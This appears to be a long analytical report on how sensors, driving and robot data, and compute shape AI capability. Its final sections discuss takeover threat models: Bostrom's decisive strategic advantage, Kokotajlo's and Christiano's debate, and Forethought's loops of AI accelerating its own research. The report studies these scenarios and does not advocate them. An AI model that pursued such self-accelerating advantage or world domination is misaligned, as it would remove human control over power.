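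Lidar's early history can show roughly how long a leading sensor takes to reach ordinary buyers. According to Velodyne, its founder David Hall installed a prototype lidar in September 2005 on his entry in a driverless vehicle race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He didn't finish, but he turned the prototype into a product, the HDL-64E. In DARPA's 2007 race, five of the six finishers carried one.

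The Puck went on general sale at $7,999 nine years after the prototype, if the 2014 announcement counts as the start of sales. The Drive says it first went on sale in 2016, which would make the lag about eleven years. Both lags fall within the eight to fourteen years that top supercomputer speeds have taken to reach the bottom of the TOP500 list.

The Puck, however, had only a quarter as many lasers as the HDL-64E, the sensor that won races, so its buyers still had a worse sensor than the racing teams of 2007. By 2025, mainstream car lidars had at least twice as many channels as the HDL-64E and cost a few hundred dollars. Channels are an incomplete measure, because the HDL-64E rotated to see in every direction and most car lidars don't. But it took between nine and twenty years for the level of detail in Hall's prototype to reach an ordinary car.

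A well-funded racing team therefore waited about two years for the technology, a laboratory with $8,000 to spend waited nine to eleven years, and a family buying a car in China waited nearly twenty. People who disagree about how quickly a sensor spreads may have different buyers in mind.

Velodyne started early, but it isn't among the five largest suppliers in China Insights Consultancy's ranking for 2024, which Hesai commissioned for a stock-market listing. Yole estimates that Chinese companies now supply about 95% of car lidars. The figures below measure different markets, so they don't show a trend. The 2026 row comes from Gasgoo's *Seyond Q2 LiDAR Shipments Surge 385%*.

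| Market | Suppliers' shares |
|---|---|
| All lidars, by revenue, 2024 (China Insights Consultancy) | Hesai 17%, Huawei 15%, RoboSense 14%, Seyond 10%, Valeo 6% |
| Long-range lidars for passenger cars, by units, 2025 (ChinaEVHome) | Hesai 43% |
| Lidars installed in Chinese passenger cars, by units, January to April 2026 (Gasgoo) | Hesai 35%, Huawei 31%, Seyond 16%, RoboSense 13% |

Lidar supply is concentrated more by country than by company. The Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense each plan to be able to make about 4 million units a year by the end of 2026. Their combined capacity would be more than twice the number of lidars that went into passenger cars in 2025, so neither is in a good position to raise prices. But a carmaker that wants to avoid Chinese suppliers has few alternatives. The American carmaker Rivian is considering making its own lidars, possibly with a Chinese partner.

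### DNA sequencers

A DNA sequencer determines the order of the four chemical letters in a sample of DNA. Most machines now in use break the DNA into short pieces and read a huge number of them at once. Software then works out how the pieces fit together.

NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* summarises the series, which falls from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold fall, or about 44% a year on average, which is faster than the fall in the price of lidar or of AI computing speed. The fall was very uneven, and was especially steep around 2008, when machines that read many pieces of DNA at once replaced an older method. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the data aren't adjusted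 for inflation, so the real fall was larger.

Evidence since 2022 is weaker. *Sequencing Costs*, a personal web page for people who train AI models on biological data, uses an August 2025 price of $3 per billion letters, described as achievable on most of the best machines. Laboratories commonly read each position in a genome about 30 times to catch errors, which means reading about 93 billion letters. At $3 per billion, sequencing a genome costs about $280, not including sample preparation. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) describes genomes for under $100, or about $1 per billion letters, but the company sells sequencers.

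These prices are for sequencing a genome, not for buying a sequencer, and the difference affects who owns the machines. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures include labour, chemicals, administration and the machines themselves, whose cost NHGRI spreads over three years. Suppose a machine costs $1 million. A centre that sequences 10,000 genomes a year pays about $33 per genome for the machine, while a hospital that sequences 200 pays about $1,700. The hospital would do better to send its samples to the centre, even if both could buy the same machine.

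Falling costs can therefore let many more people use sequencing without owning a sequencer. A patient or a small laboratory can buy a single reading for a few hundred dollars, but that doesn't give them access to anyone else's DNA data. NHGRI's costs also include submitting the results to a public database, so at least some of the centres it funds share their data. A private company that buys the same sequencer may have no obligation to share its data.

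### Satellites and the right to point them

An imaging satellite carries a telescope with a camera sensor behind it. The satellite's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A sharper picture from the same height requires a wider telescope, which makes the satellite heavier and more expensive to launch. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a typical car is about 6 pixels wide and 15 long, which is enough pixels to tell it from a lorry but far too few to read its number plate.

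Planet Labs, a Californian company that operates a large satellite fleet, offers this resolution commercially. Its *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) describes a factory for satellites of about 300 kilograms in the 30-centimetre class. The factory will be able to expand to 60 satellites a year, which is a lot for satellites but tiny compared with the millions of lidars sold annually. Most people who want an image will keep buying it from a satellite owner, just as most AI developers rent their chips.

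A register of satellite owners would therefore leave out much of what matters. A sensor's owner may not be free to use it, someone else may direct it, and neither of them necessarily decides who else gets the pictures.

Germany has bought the right to direct satellites it doesn't own. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that the interior ministry will have exclusive use of dedicated satellites, and that Germany is the first civil government to buy this service. Planet provides the satellites, and the federal mapping agency coordinates the images and distributes them to civil authorities. A count of satellites by owner would list these as Planet's, although only Germany can choose what they photograph while it has exclusive use.

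Other sensors are easier to buy than to use. In China, a company can buy a good lidar for a few hundred dollars, but it needs permission to put a driverless car on the road. China Insights Consultancy describes a pilot programme from November 2023 in which four government departments choose which automated vehicles may take part, and the approved vehicles run only in designated areas.

### Withheld images of Iran

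Paying for satellite images doesn't guarantee access to them, as Planet's customers found in 2026. In March, during the war in Iran, Planet began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days to prevent attacks on the United States and its allies. On 5 April it told customers that, at the US government's request, it would withhold images of Iran and the wider conflict region indefinitely. *'It probably will start a precedent'* reports that the decision also covered images going back to 9 March.

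On 5 April, journalists, aid workers and other customers lost access to recent images of Iran from Planet, one of the main commercial suppliers, even though the number of satellites over the country and their resolution hadn't changed. In early March, when there was confusion about strikes on an Iranian school, Planet's images had revealed the extent of the damage.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, thought the restriction would do more to limit what the American public knew than to affect the fighting. She added that people also use such images to follow refugees, assess damage and monitor crops. Operators have long obscured individual military sites, but as far as she knew nobody had withheld images of such a large region before.

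Her argument about the battlefield is hard for outsiders to assess, because the longer restriction removed the evidence they would need. The 14-day delay had already made the images much less useful for finding anything that moves, such as a ship or a missile launcher. But older pictures can still help an attacker find buildings and check whether an earlier strike hit them, so the longer restriction could have had some military value.

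SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, three months after the restriction was announced. A three-month delay makes images useless to an aid agency that needs to know which roads are open this week, but it may hardly matter to someone collecting images to train an AI model.

Withholding images is also much easier than withholding chips. A government that wants to keep chips from a country has to watch factories, ports and data centres, and smugglers still get some through. Planet could cut off customers everywhere with one decision, because the images were on its own systems. But the decision applied only to Planet's images, and a request from the US government doesn't bind satellite operators in other countries.

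That gives governments a reason to want satellites they control. Germany's contract offers some protection, since Planet will run the data service on European servers, and the US government would find it harder to withhold images already stored there. It is less clear what would happen to new images if the US government asked Planet to stop supplying them, because the German company that won the contract belongs to an American one.

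## What sensors add to an AI system and who holds the data

Planet's customers lost access to images its satellites had already taken. After collection, sensor data must go through several more steps before it improves an AI system, and at each step someone may be able to block others' access.

### From the sensor to the finished system

Sensors have to be put in the right place, and the owner of that place usually decides who may install them. This favours insiders, as shown by a remark Sotala reports from Demis Hassabis about adding sensors to Google's data centres. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, belongs to Google, and an outsider with an equally good model would have had a much harder time getting the sensors installed. Sotala expects the process to reinforce itself, because better pattern recognition makes larger datasets worth paying for, and larger datasets make further work on pattern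 recognition more profitable.

The recordings then have to be sent and stored. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 8,192 hours of Nvidia's own driving video, from three cameras that each took ten small images a second. Before compression, that comes to about 64 gigabytes an hour and 525 terabytes in all. For cameras in a customer's car, the carmaker writes the software that stores and sends the recordings, so it can keep them from its rivals and even from the driver.

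Next, somebody has to pick out the useful parts of the data and label them. Most driving is uneventful. In Nvidia's data, the car kept its lane 91.8% of the time, and only 3% of the data, about 250 of 8,192 hours, showed lane changes. Naumann and colleagues labelled the manoeuvres automatically by comparing the car's path with detailed lane maps. A rival with the same video but no such maps would have needed another method.

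Driving models can be small enough to train with little computing. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 447,000 hours of driving by employees of Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google. The largest had only 118 million parameters. The paper's description implies that the biggest training runs took roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would probably cost less than $1,000 on rented H100s. At $25 an hour, the drivers' wages would come to about $11 million. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the computing used to extract the models' inputs, such as the positions of cars, people and traffic lights, from raw sensor signals. Even so, the driving is the part a small competitor couldn't have afforded.

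The finished system also needs live sensors, preferably similar to the ones that recorded its training data. Cameras and lidars are now cheap enough that their price excludes few people, although a driverless car still needs a permit. The operator can then record what the system does and train the next version on those recordings. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing studies of robot learning don't measure how much a deployed robot gains from its own new experience, so the value of this retraining is largely unknown.

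### Pooling recordings and pooling chips

Suppose ten laboratories each have 1,000 chips and 1,000 hours of driving video. Pooling their chips would give none of them more computing, because each could use all 10,000 for only a tenth of the time. But if they pooled their video, each would have all 10,000 hours all the time. On the error curve that Naumann and colleagues found, the added video would remove about 60% of the error that more data can remove, for all ten laboratories.

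Suppose one of the ten has 100,000 hours of data. It would still have all of them after sharing them, but it would lose its lead, so it has good reason to keep them private. It could also sell copies and keep using the original.

Rivals can make their own recordings even if a company keeps its recordings private, and a car with sensors records everyone around it as well as its own driver. Baniodeh and colleagues tested how useful such observations are by training models without the paths of Waymo's own cars. A model learned as much about driving the Waymo car from about ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, though, so they may be less useful to a company with different sensors.

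### What more driving data buys

The model in Nvidia's study uses the current camera image to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. The main test measures how far the end of the predicted path is from where the human driver went. Naumann and colleagues trained the model on ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. The error fell towards a floor with an exponent of about −0.40, so each doubling of the data removed about 24% of the error above the floor.

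The last doubling of driving data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the average miss by only 2.6%, from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues estimated how much more driving would be needed to reduce it further.

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

These estimates may be too low, because earlier versions of the curve underestimated the data needed. One predicted that 4,793 hours of data would bring the error down to a level that took 8,192 hours to reach.

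A small model can also make data look less useful than it is. When the researchers enlarged the model from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters, it reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of driving data, 63% less than the smaller model needed. A company with less driving data can therefore make up for some of the shortfall with a bigger model, which takes more compute.

Predicting a human driver's path is also easier than driving. When Naumann and colleagues used their models to steer a simulated car on two motorway routes, the results stopped improving at 256 hours of training data. The car went about a kilometre on average before it left the road. Good drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and a small mistake soon leads the model into situations that its training data doesn't cover.

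Baniodeh and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Waymo's data. They ran their models in 30-second simulated scenarios and counted a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute, model size and dataset size grew together. The Waymo models had five seconds of history and the exact positions of other vehicles, while Nvidia's had only images from a single moment, so it is hard to say why only Waymo's improved.

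Waymo's error curves also seem to approach a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is due to the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of each scene. If the simplified description contributes, keeping more of the sensor data could reduce errors that a larger model can't.

### Twice the data or twice the compute

The clearest comparison comes from *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study from valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the French car-parts maker Valeo. The researchers trained more than 200 models to continue a driving video from its first frame, varying model size, training length and the amount of distinct footage.

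For the best mix of model size and training length at each level of compute, the loss on unseen video followed this curve, where C is training compute in trillions of FLOP:

Loss = 0.0522 + 0.5955 × C^(−0.154)

One experiment tested the value of data by varying the amount of footage used to train a model with 135 million parameters, while keeping the length of training fixed. Cutting the distinct footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though the model then saw each clip about 200 times. According to the curve, doubling the compute from the same starting point would lower the loss by 0.0042. One doubling of compute was therefore worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in footage, which is about seven doublings.

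That ratio holds only while the footage isn't the bottleneck. With 5.5 hours of footage, repeated about 2,000 times, the loss became much worse. Larger models trained for longer would need more distinct footage. The test also measures how well a model predicts 2.5-second video clips, not how well it drives. The full collection covers 28 countries, so 55 hours from it are probably worth much more than 55 hours from one town.

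In Waymo's study, data and compute complement each other. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44. A developer that doubles its compute should make its model about 1.55 times as large and train it on about 1.36 times as many examples. A developer with twice as many examples needs almost five times as much compute to make the best use of them. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, and they needed far more data for their size. A company with many chips would therefore soon run short of examples without a fleet, and even a company with a large fleet would leave much of its data underused if it had few chips.

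### Robots

Drivers produce recordings just by driving, but few robots do useful work yet, so developers usually have to pay people to demonstrate tasks. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper source, video from head-mounted cameras worn by people working with their hands. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video, then on a small number of robot demonstrations for each task. The tasks included rolling up a shirt, picking one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

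The robot's average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 9.5 percentage points per doubling. The error in predicting human hand movements fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours. Zheng and colleagues give the formula as 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D), with D in hours, but this would make the average squared error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D is probably in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015.

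*IronMind* (2026) reports a similar straight line for a humanoid robot. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) describes a test with recordings of robots instead of people. Lin and colleagues varied the number of places and objects in the recordings. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) gives the exponents they found.

| Study | Data | Test | Effect of doubling the data |
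|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000–20,000 hours of human video | Five tasks on a real robot | Score rises 9.5 points |
| *IronMind* | 250–10,000 hours of human video | Prediction loss on unseen recordings | Loss falls by 0.017 |
| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | 100,000–1 million robot demonstrations | Average task score | Shortfall from a perfect score falls 7% (exponent −0.10) |
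| Lin and colleagues | Varying numbers of places and objects | Single tasks in new places with new objects | Error falls 27–44% (exponent −0.45 to −0.84) |

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but variety in the data seems to help much more than volume. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in the study of places and objects, extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. It also warns that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. A company that can film in a thousand homes may therefore have a bigger advantage than one that films a thousand times as long in its own laboratory.

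Robots need far more data for precise work. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the number of demonstrations a robot needs grows exponentially as the permitted error approaches a limit. If halving the margin above that limit takes 10 times as many demonstrations, halving it again takes 100 times as many as that, or 1,000 times the original number. A robot that puts plates in a rack may need only a modest dataset, while one that assembles watches could need more data than anyone has collected.

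There is much less evidence on how much compute helps in robotics. Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers and found 26 that varied the amount of data but only one that varied compute. More recently, *RoboJEPA* (2026) showed that models that predict what a robot's camera will see next improve predictably with training compute, though the scaling exponent changes as compute grows. A forecast that assumes a constant exponent could therefore be far off.

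### Combining several sensors

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes two ways to combine data from several sensors. A developer can train a separate network for each sensor and merge their outputs, or train one model on all the signals together.

Suppose one network misses 5% of pedestrians in camera images and another misses 4% in lidar data. If the car brakes whenever either network reports a person, and the misses are independent, it overlooks one pedestrian in 500. But heavy rain can blind both sensors at once, so the real figure would be worse. The car would also brake for either network's false alarms. A single model trained on both kinds of data can learn when each sensor is reliable and can use faint signs that neither network would report alone.

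Nvidia's study used a single model that turns each camera's image into a list of numbers and learns how much weight to give each list. With 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras to the front one made almost no difference to lane keeping but reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%. A developer with only the front camera would need about three to four times as much driving data to get the same improvement in lane changes, going by the study's fitted curve.

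The choice also affects who can take part. A small company can train a radar network on radar recordings alone and add it to a system that somebody else built. A single model needs recordings from every sensor running on the same vehicle at the same time, which fewer organisations have. Schiestle and Imbrie think that lessons from one approach can help with the other. For example, a system of separate networks might show that a new sensor is useful and so lead to a better single model.

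### Private fleets and public datasets

Public driving datasets are tiny compared with what the leading companies have.

| Collection | Hours of driving | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, in the study by Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 | Waymo |
| Nvidia's, in the study by Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 | Nvidia |
| NATIX's, in the study by Besnier and colleagues | 5,500 | 100 hours public by August 2026, over 2,000 planned |
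| nuPlan | 1,282 | Public |
| Lyft | 1,001 | Public |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 574 | Public |
| nuScenes | 15 | Public |

Waymo's private collection is about 350 times as large as nuPlan, the largest public dataset in the table, and almost 800 times as large as Waymo's own public dataset. Waymo probably has much more, since the study left out all driving by Waymo's automated cars. Other carmakers may hold even more, because companies need not describe their recordings unless they want to publish a study.

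If Nvidia's curve held that far, training on Waymo's 447,000 hours instead of nuPlan's 1,282 (about 350 times as much data) would reduce the average error by about 12%. That probably understates the value of the extra data, because the curve comes from a small model and averages hide rare events. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 hours, Waymo's collection has about 45 examples of it and nuPlan most likely has none.

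The robotics company Generalist AI says it has more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. *Physical AI* notes that this figure comes from a company blog and that nobody has reviewed it independently. The largest dataset in the study of robot demonstrations had 1 million demonstrations, or about 8,300 hours if each lasted 30 seconds. Generalist AI also reports in its blog that error falls as a power law in the amount of data, but that small models stop improving.

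Collections of this size are expensive but can be replicated. Recording 270,000 hours would take 135 people a year if each recorded 2,000 hours. A university couldn't pay for that, but a rival with tens of millions of dollars could, if it had the equipment and enough different places to record in. Renting chips for the largest known training run would cost far more, in the hundreds of millions.

### Simulation, video and synthetic data

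Private recordings would matter much less if developers could get the same experience from simulation. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that this is possible. The researchers, based at two universities, used Waymo's public dataset to compare a model that imitates human drivers with one that trains by trial and error in a simulator.

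The model trained to imitate human drivers improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. The model trained through simulated practice used at most 10,000 real scenes, or 25 hours, but had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to its destinations. Once a developer has a modest number of real scenes, simulated practice can therefore help more than further recordings of people driving.

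The test left out some of the hardest parts of driving. Jeon and colleagues removed scenes with traffic lights because of limits in the simulator, and the models received the positions of other vehicles as data instead of finding them in camera images. The models also tended to detect too late which nearby vehicle was about to cause a collision. Simulation seems to substitute well for recordings of how people steer and brake, but less well for recordings of what the world looks like and what other people do in an emergency.

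Sartor and Thompson point out that a person operating a robot by hand can produce at most 24 hours of training data a day, while a simulator can produce as much as its owner's compute allows. But robots trained in simulation often perform poorly in the real world. If simulators improve enough to fix this, companies that own robot fleets will lose some of their advantage, and developers with the most chips will gain one.

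Synthetic video still depends on real recordings. Besnier and colleagues used their 5,500 hours of footage to train a 9-billion-parameter model that generates driving scenes, and released it publicly. By their figures, the main training run took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $5,000 of rented H100 time. Anyone can use the model to generate practice material without the original footage, so some of the value of those recordings has spread. But the model is unreliable for events that were very rare in that footage, and the owner of a larger collection can train a better one.

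Internet video is of limited help with driving because, according to Besnier and colleagues, cost and privacy law prevent developers from freely collecting driving footage from the web. Video of people is more promising for robots. In *EgoScale*, a model trained on the head-camera video did better on most tasks than one trained only on about 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. With both kinds of data, the robot learned to fold a shirt from 100 human demonstrations and only one robot demonstration, and succeeded 88% of the time, whereas it failed without either kind.

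This weakens the position of companies whose main asset is a large store of robot recordings, since a head camera costs far less than a robot. But whoever films people at work can keep the recordings, and the tacit knowledge in them, private. Much of the video in *EgoScale* came from shops, repair businesses, kitchens and building sites, where somebody had to give permission to film.

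## When a time lag becomes a lasting lead

Many of the advantages described so far only delay rivals. A rival can collect its own driving data or wait for cheaper chips, and eventually it reaches the leader's current level. How much the delay matters depends on how far the leader has advanced by then.

### Months and points

Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 15 points a year, slightly faster than the recent rate of 14. A rival four months behind would trail by 5 points. If progress triples to 45 points a year and the rival stays four months behind, the gap grows to 15 points.

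For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months later, are five points apart in Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a year later, are fifteen points apart.

The gap takes four months to reach its new size, because the rival first has to make the gains that the leader made at the old pace. After two months, the gap is 10 points. The lag stays the same throughout, so someone who tracked only the lag would miss the change in the gap.

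The gap grows less, or not at all, if the lag shortens as progress speeds up.

| Pace of progress | Gap if the lag stays at 4 months | Gap if it falls to 2 months | Gap if it falls to 1.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 45 points a year | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |

Frontier AI progress became more than twice as fast in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. This allows a rough test of whether lags shrink as progress speeds up. If they shrink in proportion, the time by which open-weight models trail the frontier should have fallen by more than half since then.

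The time open-weight models take to overtake record-setting models shows no sign of having halved since the change. By Epoch AI's central scores, an open-weight model overtook Claude 3 Opus after five months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after six, both from before the change. After the change, it took nine months to overtake o3 and eight to overtake GPT-5. The median lag is five months for the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and seven months for the ten later ones that an open-weight model has overtaken. There are too few models, and their scores are too uncertain, to prove that the lag grew.

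### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that rivals can no longer contest. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of his book, Katja Grace (2014) writes that he means technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination.

Bostrom compares two lengths of time. The first is the leading project's usual lead in a technology race, which in past races ranged from about a month to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the American project. The second is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that takes days, the leader will probably finish before anybody else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will make the transition at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom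 thinks either outcome is possible.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that the leader would need an enormous jump. A $1 billion project that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. He accepted that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace added that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its improvement comes mainly from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast.

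The atomic bomb also shows that a long lead in an important weapon need not be decisive. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and recovered. Whoever is right, the United States already made up a large part of the world economy, and a small group with the same bomb would have found it much harder to dominate.

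### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was quite possible even if AI progress were gradual. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered the world in the industrial era, because new kinds of ships and aircraft repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

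A leading project could stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries private. Even if research sped up tenfold, leaks and spying would not, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy was much leakier than one AI company.

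Christiano objected that companies already use each other's private innovations by paying for them. A project that refuses to sell has less money for computers and other people's inventions, so it falls behind projects that trade. He found the argument he was objecting to more plausible for a major country than for a company. Another critic observed that the 30-year figure comes from countries that already made up a large share of the world economy. A project one hundred-thousandth the size of that economy needs about 17 doublings to match it, while a country with an eighth of it needs only three.

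The naval examples also partly weaken Kokotajlo's argument. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched by Britain in 1906, made existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had the shipyards to build new ones, so it could then compete from a nearly equal start. In such a race, a secret design matters less than the capacity to build, and for AI that capacity is mostly chips.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a different reason, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret discoveries and its rival makes 100 discoveries a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 a year, the same 100 secrets give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. The leader would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

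If every project kept everything secret, the lag in months would stay constant while the gap in discoveries grew, as in the first column of the table above. But if the leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from a common pool, anything that speeds up the pool also speeds up the leader's rivals. The lag then shrinks almost in proportion to the speedup, as in the last column. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be nearly as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

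He kept two of his claims: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive if progress were that fast, and that leads of this length are common today. The dispute is therefore about how much of its progress a leader shares with its rivals. The lags of open-weight models suggest that the shared portion has been smaller than his correction assumes, at least since 2024, when leading developers had already stopped publishing most of their methods.

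More recently, Kokotajlo has argued that copying would be far too slow once one side has superhuman AI and the other doesn't. Human engineers would take months to work out how a new product was made, and by then the leader would have replaced it. If the leader is moving at 100 times the normal speed, it makes 50 years of normal progress in six months. The obvious reply is that the rival would also use AI to copy, and that copying a product is easier than inventing it. Foreign firms might even rent the leader's AI to do it, unless the leader stopped them. The capability of the rival's AI at the start of the fast period is therefore very important. Of two rivals six months behind, the one whose AI can already do research is in a much better position.

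### Three feedback loops

All of this assumes faster progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make them. The odds below are for each loop by itself and leave out obstacles such as regulation or war.

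| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Forethought calls the numbers very rough. It expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how they do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on expertise that engineers pass on in person. Automating factories also requires advanced robots.

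A software loop would benefit whoever already has the most AI chips and the best methods. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers or twice as many experiments, and nobody can build new chip factories in the few months the loop might take. Power could end up with one country, most likely the United States, or even one company.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, with Google DeepMind between them, so chips alone would not have produced a single winner. The leader in a software loop would still have had two close competitors, though a university with a few hundred chips could not have caught up on its own.

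If chip design matters too, the leader needs companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These companies can benefit without owning any AI by asking for money or access to the models. Chip design could still favour a developer such as Google that designs its own chips, because a factory can often start making a new design without much delay. Better factory equipment takes longer and would usually reach several chip designers.

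Chip production would distribute power most widely because it also requires mines, power stations and construction. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states might do well at this, since they can build quickly and have permissive regulations. The loop that would concentrate power the most is also the least likely to keep accelerating. Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90% when all three loops run together.

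### When a software lead grows

Whether a software loop keeps accelerating depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time research effort doubles, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 times.

In the simplest version of this model, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if doubling the research more than doubles efficiency, and more time if it falls short of that. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000x, would take if the first took a month.

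| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months |

All five values lie within Forethought's range, so the model predicts hardly anything yet. It does show that a short lag is more dangerous when the value is higher. Suppose a rival follows the same path one month behind, and the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's after the first month. After six months, the leader's software is about five times as efficient as the rival's if the value is 1.2, but only 1.3 times as efficient if it is 0.7.

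The estimate may be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. But those researchers also had many more chips for their experiments each year. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than expected from the historical data. The switch to transformers supports this concern, since its benefit grew with the amount of compute.

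Forethought thinks AI researchers could find ways around both this shortage of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. More efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips and finish each training run sooner. That seems right for experiments that give the same result at small scale, but it is less convincing for methods whose benefits appear only in very large runs.

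A software loop could also slow down after a fast start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, this happens after software improves about 1,000-fold, and later gains have to come from better chips and more factories. A rival that survives the fast period could catch up in software while the leader waits for new hardware. The rival's chances would depend on whether the leader had used the fast period to secure the chip supply.

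### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

AI companies already use AI to write code, read papers and produce training data. But the share of this work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so research runs about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI writes nearly all the code. The other 70% might be spent waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

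Results are a better guide to whether AI has greatly accelerated AI research. If it had, the best models should be improving faster than before. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Epoch AI describes growth over the whole period as linear.

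The index's trend can look straight even if progress has sped up modestly. In the decomposition that attributed 14% of progress to faster chips, better methods account for about 46%. If methods had improved twice as fast for the whole ten months after GPT-5, the index should have risen by almost 6 additional points, which would be easy to notice. If they had improved a quarter faster, it should have risen by only 1.4 additional points, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

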